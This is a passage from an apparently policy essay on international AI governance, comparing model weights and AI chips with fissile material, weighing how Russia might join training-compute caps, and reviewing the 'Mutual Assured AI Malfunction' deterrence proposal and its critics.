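Washington and Moscow also acted together against a country outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In August 1977 Moscow told Washington that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. American satellites confirmed it, and pressure from several governments made South Africa abandon the preparations. South Africa still built six bombs, which it later dismantled. China refused to join the treaty until 1992, so the treaty survived for more than two decades with a nuclear-armed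 power outside it.

### How weights differ from fissile material

Inspectors can control fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium in a nuclear weapon, because it is scarce and hard to make. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly the amount needed for one bomb, and it can check a country's stocks by weighing them. Model weights have none of these properties, and AI chips are a closer match to fissile material.

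| | Fissile material | Model weights | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making more | Requires an enrichment plant or a reactor | Requires a copy of a file | Requires one of very few advanced factories |
| Checking what a state holds | Inspectors weigh stocks and study production records | No known way to prove that no copy remains | Inspectors count chips at declared sites |
| Value over time | Lasts for decades | Falls as better models appear | Falls over several years |
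| Civilian uses | Few | Very many | Very many |

Inspection could give the world good reason to believe that South Africa had accounted for all its bomb material, but it couldn't show that Sber had given up Qwen, because Sber could delete the model and download it again the same evening. Controls on weights therefore have to work before publication, and later controls have to focus on the machines that run them. Because weights become outdated quickly, even a temporary delay is useful.

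### Bringing Russia in

Russia says the UN should lead on AI rules and that small groups of Western countries should not write them for everyone else. In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group of large non-Western economies that includes Russia, China and Iran, said the UN should be at the center of AI governance and defended each country's right to regulate AI in its own way. Putin is skeptical of bans and argued in November 2023 that if Russia banned AI, others would develop it and Russia would fall behind.

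Russia has been the most consistent opponent of new binding law on autonomous weapons, arguing that existing humanitarian law is enough. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on such weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. On November 21, 2026, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing rules but left open whether these would be binding. Russia had resisted binding rules there, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had also resisted them and proposed a nonbinding agreement.

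Russia has joined the new World AI Cooperation Organization. Its digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, signed the founding agreement, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026). The organization's declared aims are cooperation and the safe, fair development of AI, and it is not known to have any power to limit training. If China and the United States agreed on rules, China could still use the organization to propose them to Russia and Iran, without American officials having to negotiate with either.

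Russia would be much more likely to accept a high cap on training than a low one. Moscow would almost certainly see a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which Sber has already passed, as an attempt to keep it in third place or lower. Russia would give up little by agreeing to a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. Washington and Beijing could offer it monitored computing time or access to strong closed models in return for inspections.

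Relief from sanctions would be worth more to Moscow, but much of it is outside Washington and Beijing's control because the European Union, Britain and Japan have their own measures. All three would judge a deal partly by what it meant for Ukraine. The North Korean precedent is also a reason not to give Russia a veto. Russia could join as an ordinary member, subject to inspection, while Washington and Beijing kept control of enforcement decisions.

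Washington and Beijing might start with a smaller request, that Russia pledge to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States and China have agreed on this principle, as AsiaOne noted, but Russia is not known to have done so. Moscow could make the pledge without giving up any chips or models. If it refused, the other two would learn something about their chances of reaching a more demanding agreement.

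### Threats of force

Some strategists would rely less on Russia's consent. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that sought dominance through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might start with spying and covert interference, move on to cyberattacks on the training run, and finally bomb the data center.

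Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that rivals already have these abilities, so the danger exists whether or not anyone adopts deterrence as policy. They want governments to make clear what would provoke an attack and to build data centers away from cities. They combine deterrence with nonproliferation, under which governments would track advanced chips and protect weights from theft.

Critics doubt that the threat would work as intended. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation questioned how well the comparison with nuclear deterrence holds. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but nobody agrees on which training run would count as a bid for dominance. Jason Ross Arnold argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a state might miss a dangerous project or attack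 a harmless one. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without perfect information and that the alternatives are worse.

Observation is an especially serious problem with sanctioned states, because intelligence agencies might miss a cluster big enough to train GigaChat. Bombing a data center also doesn't destroy weights that people have copied elsewhere. Iranian developers can still download Llama and Qwen after the strike on Sharif University.

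Russia and North Korea both have nuclear weapons, so a threat to bomb their data centers would be hard to believe, and carrying it out could do far more harm than a mediocre language model would. Covert sabotage is more credible, but Russia could retaliate by sabotaging American or Chinese data centers. Iran is the only one of the three without a nuclear deterrent, and it has no large training run to stop.

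Threats also make inspections harder to get. Inspectors need a government to declare where its chips are, but a government that fears attack has a strong reason to scatter and hide them. Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency in July 2025, within weeks of Israeli and American strikes on its nuclear sites.
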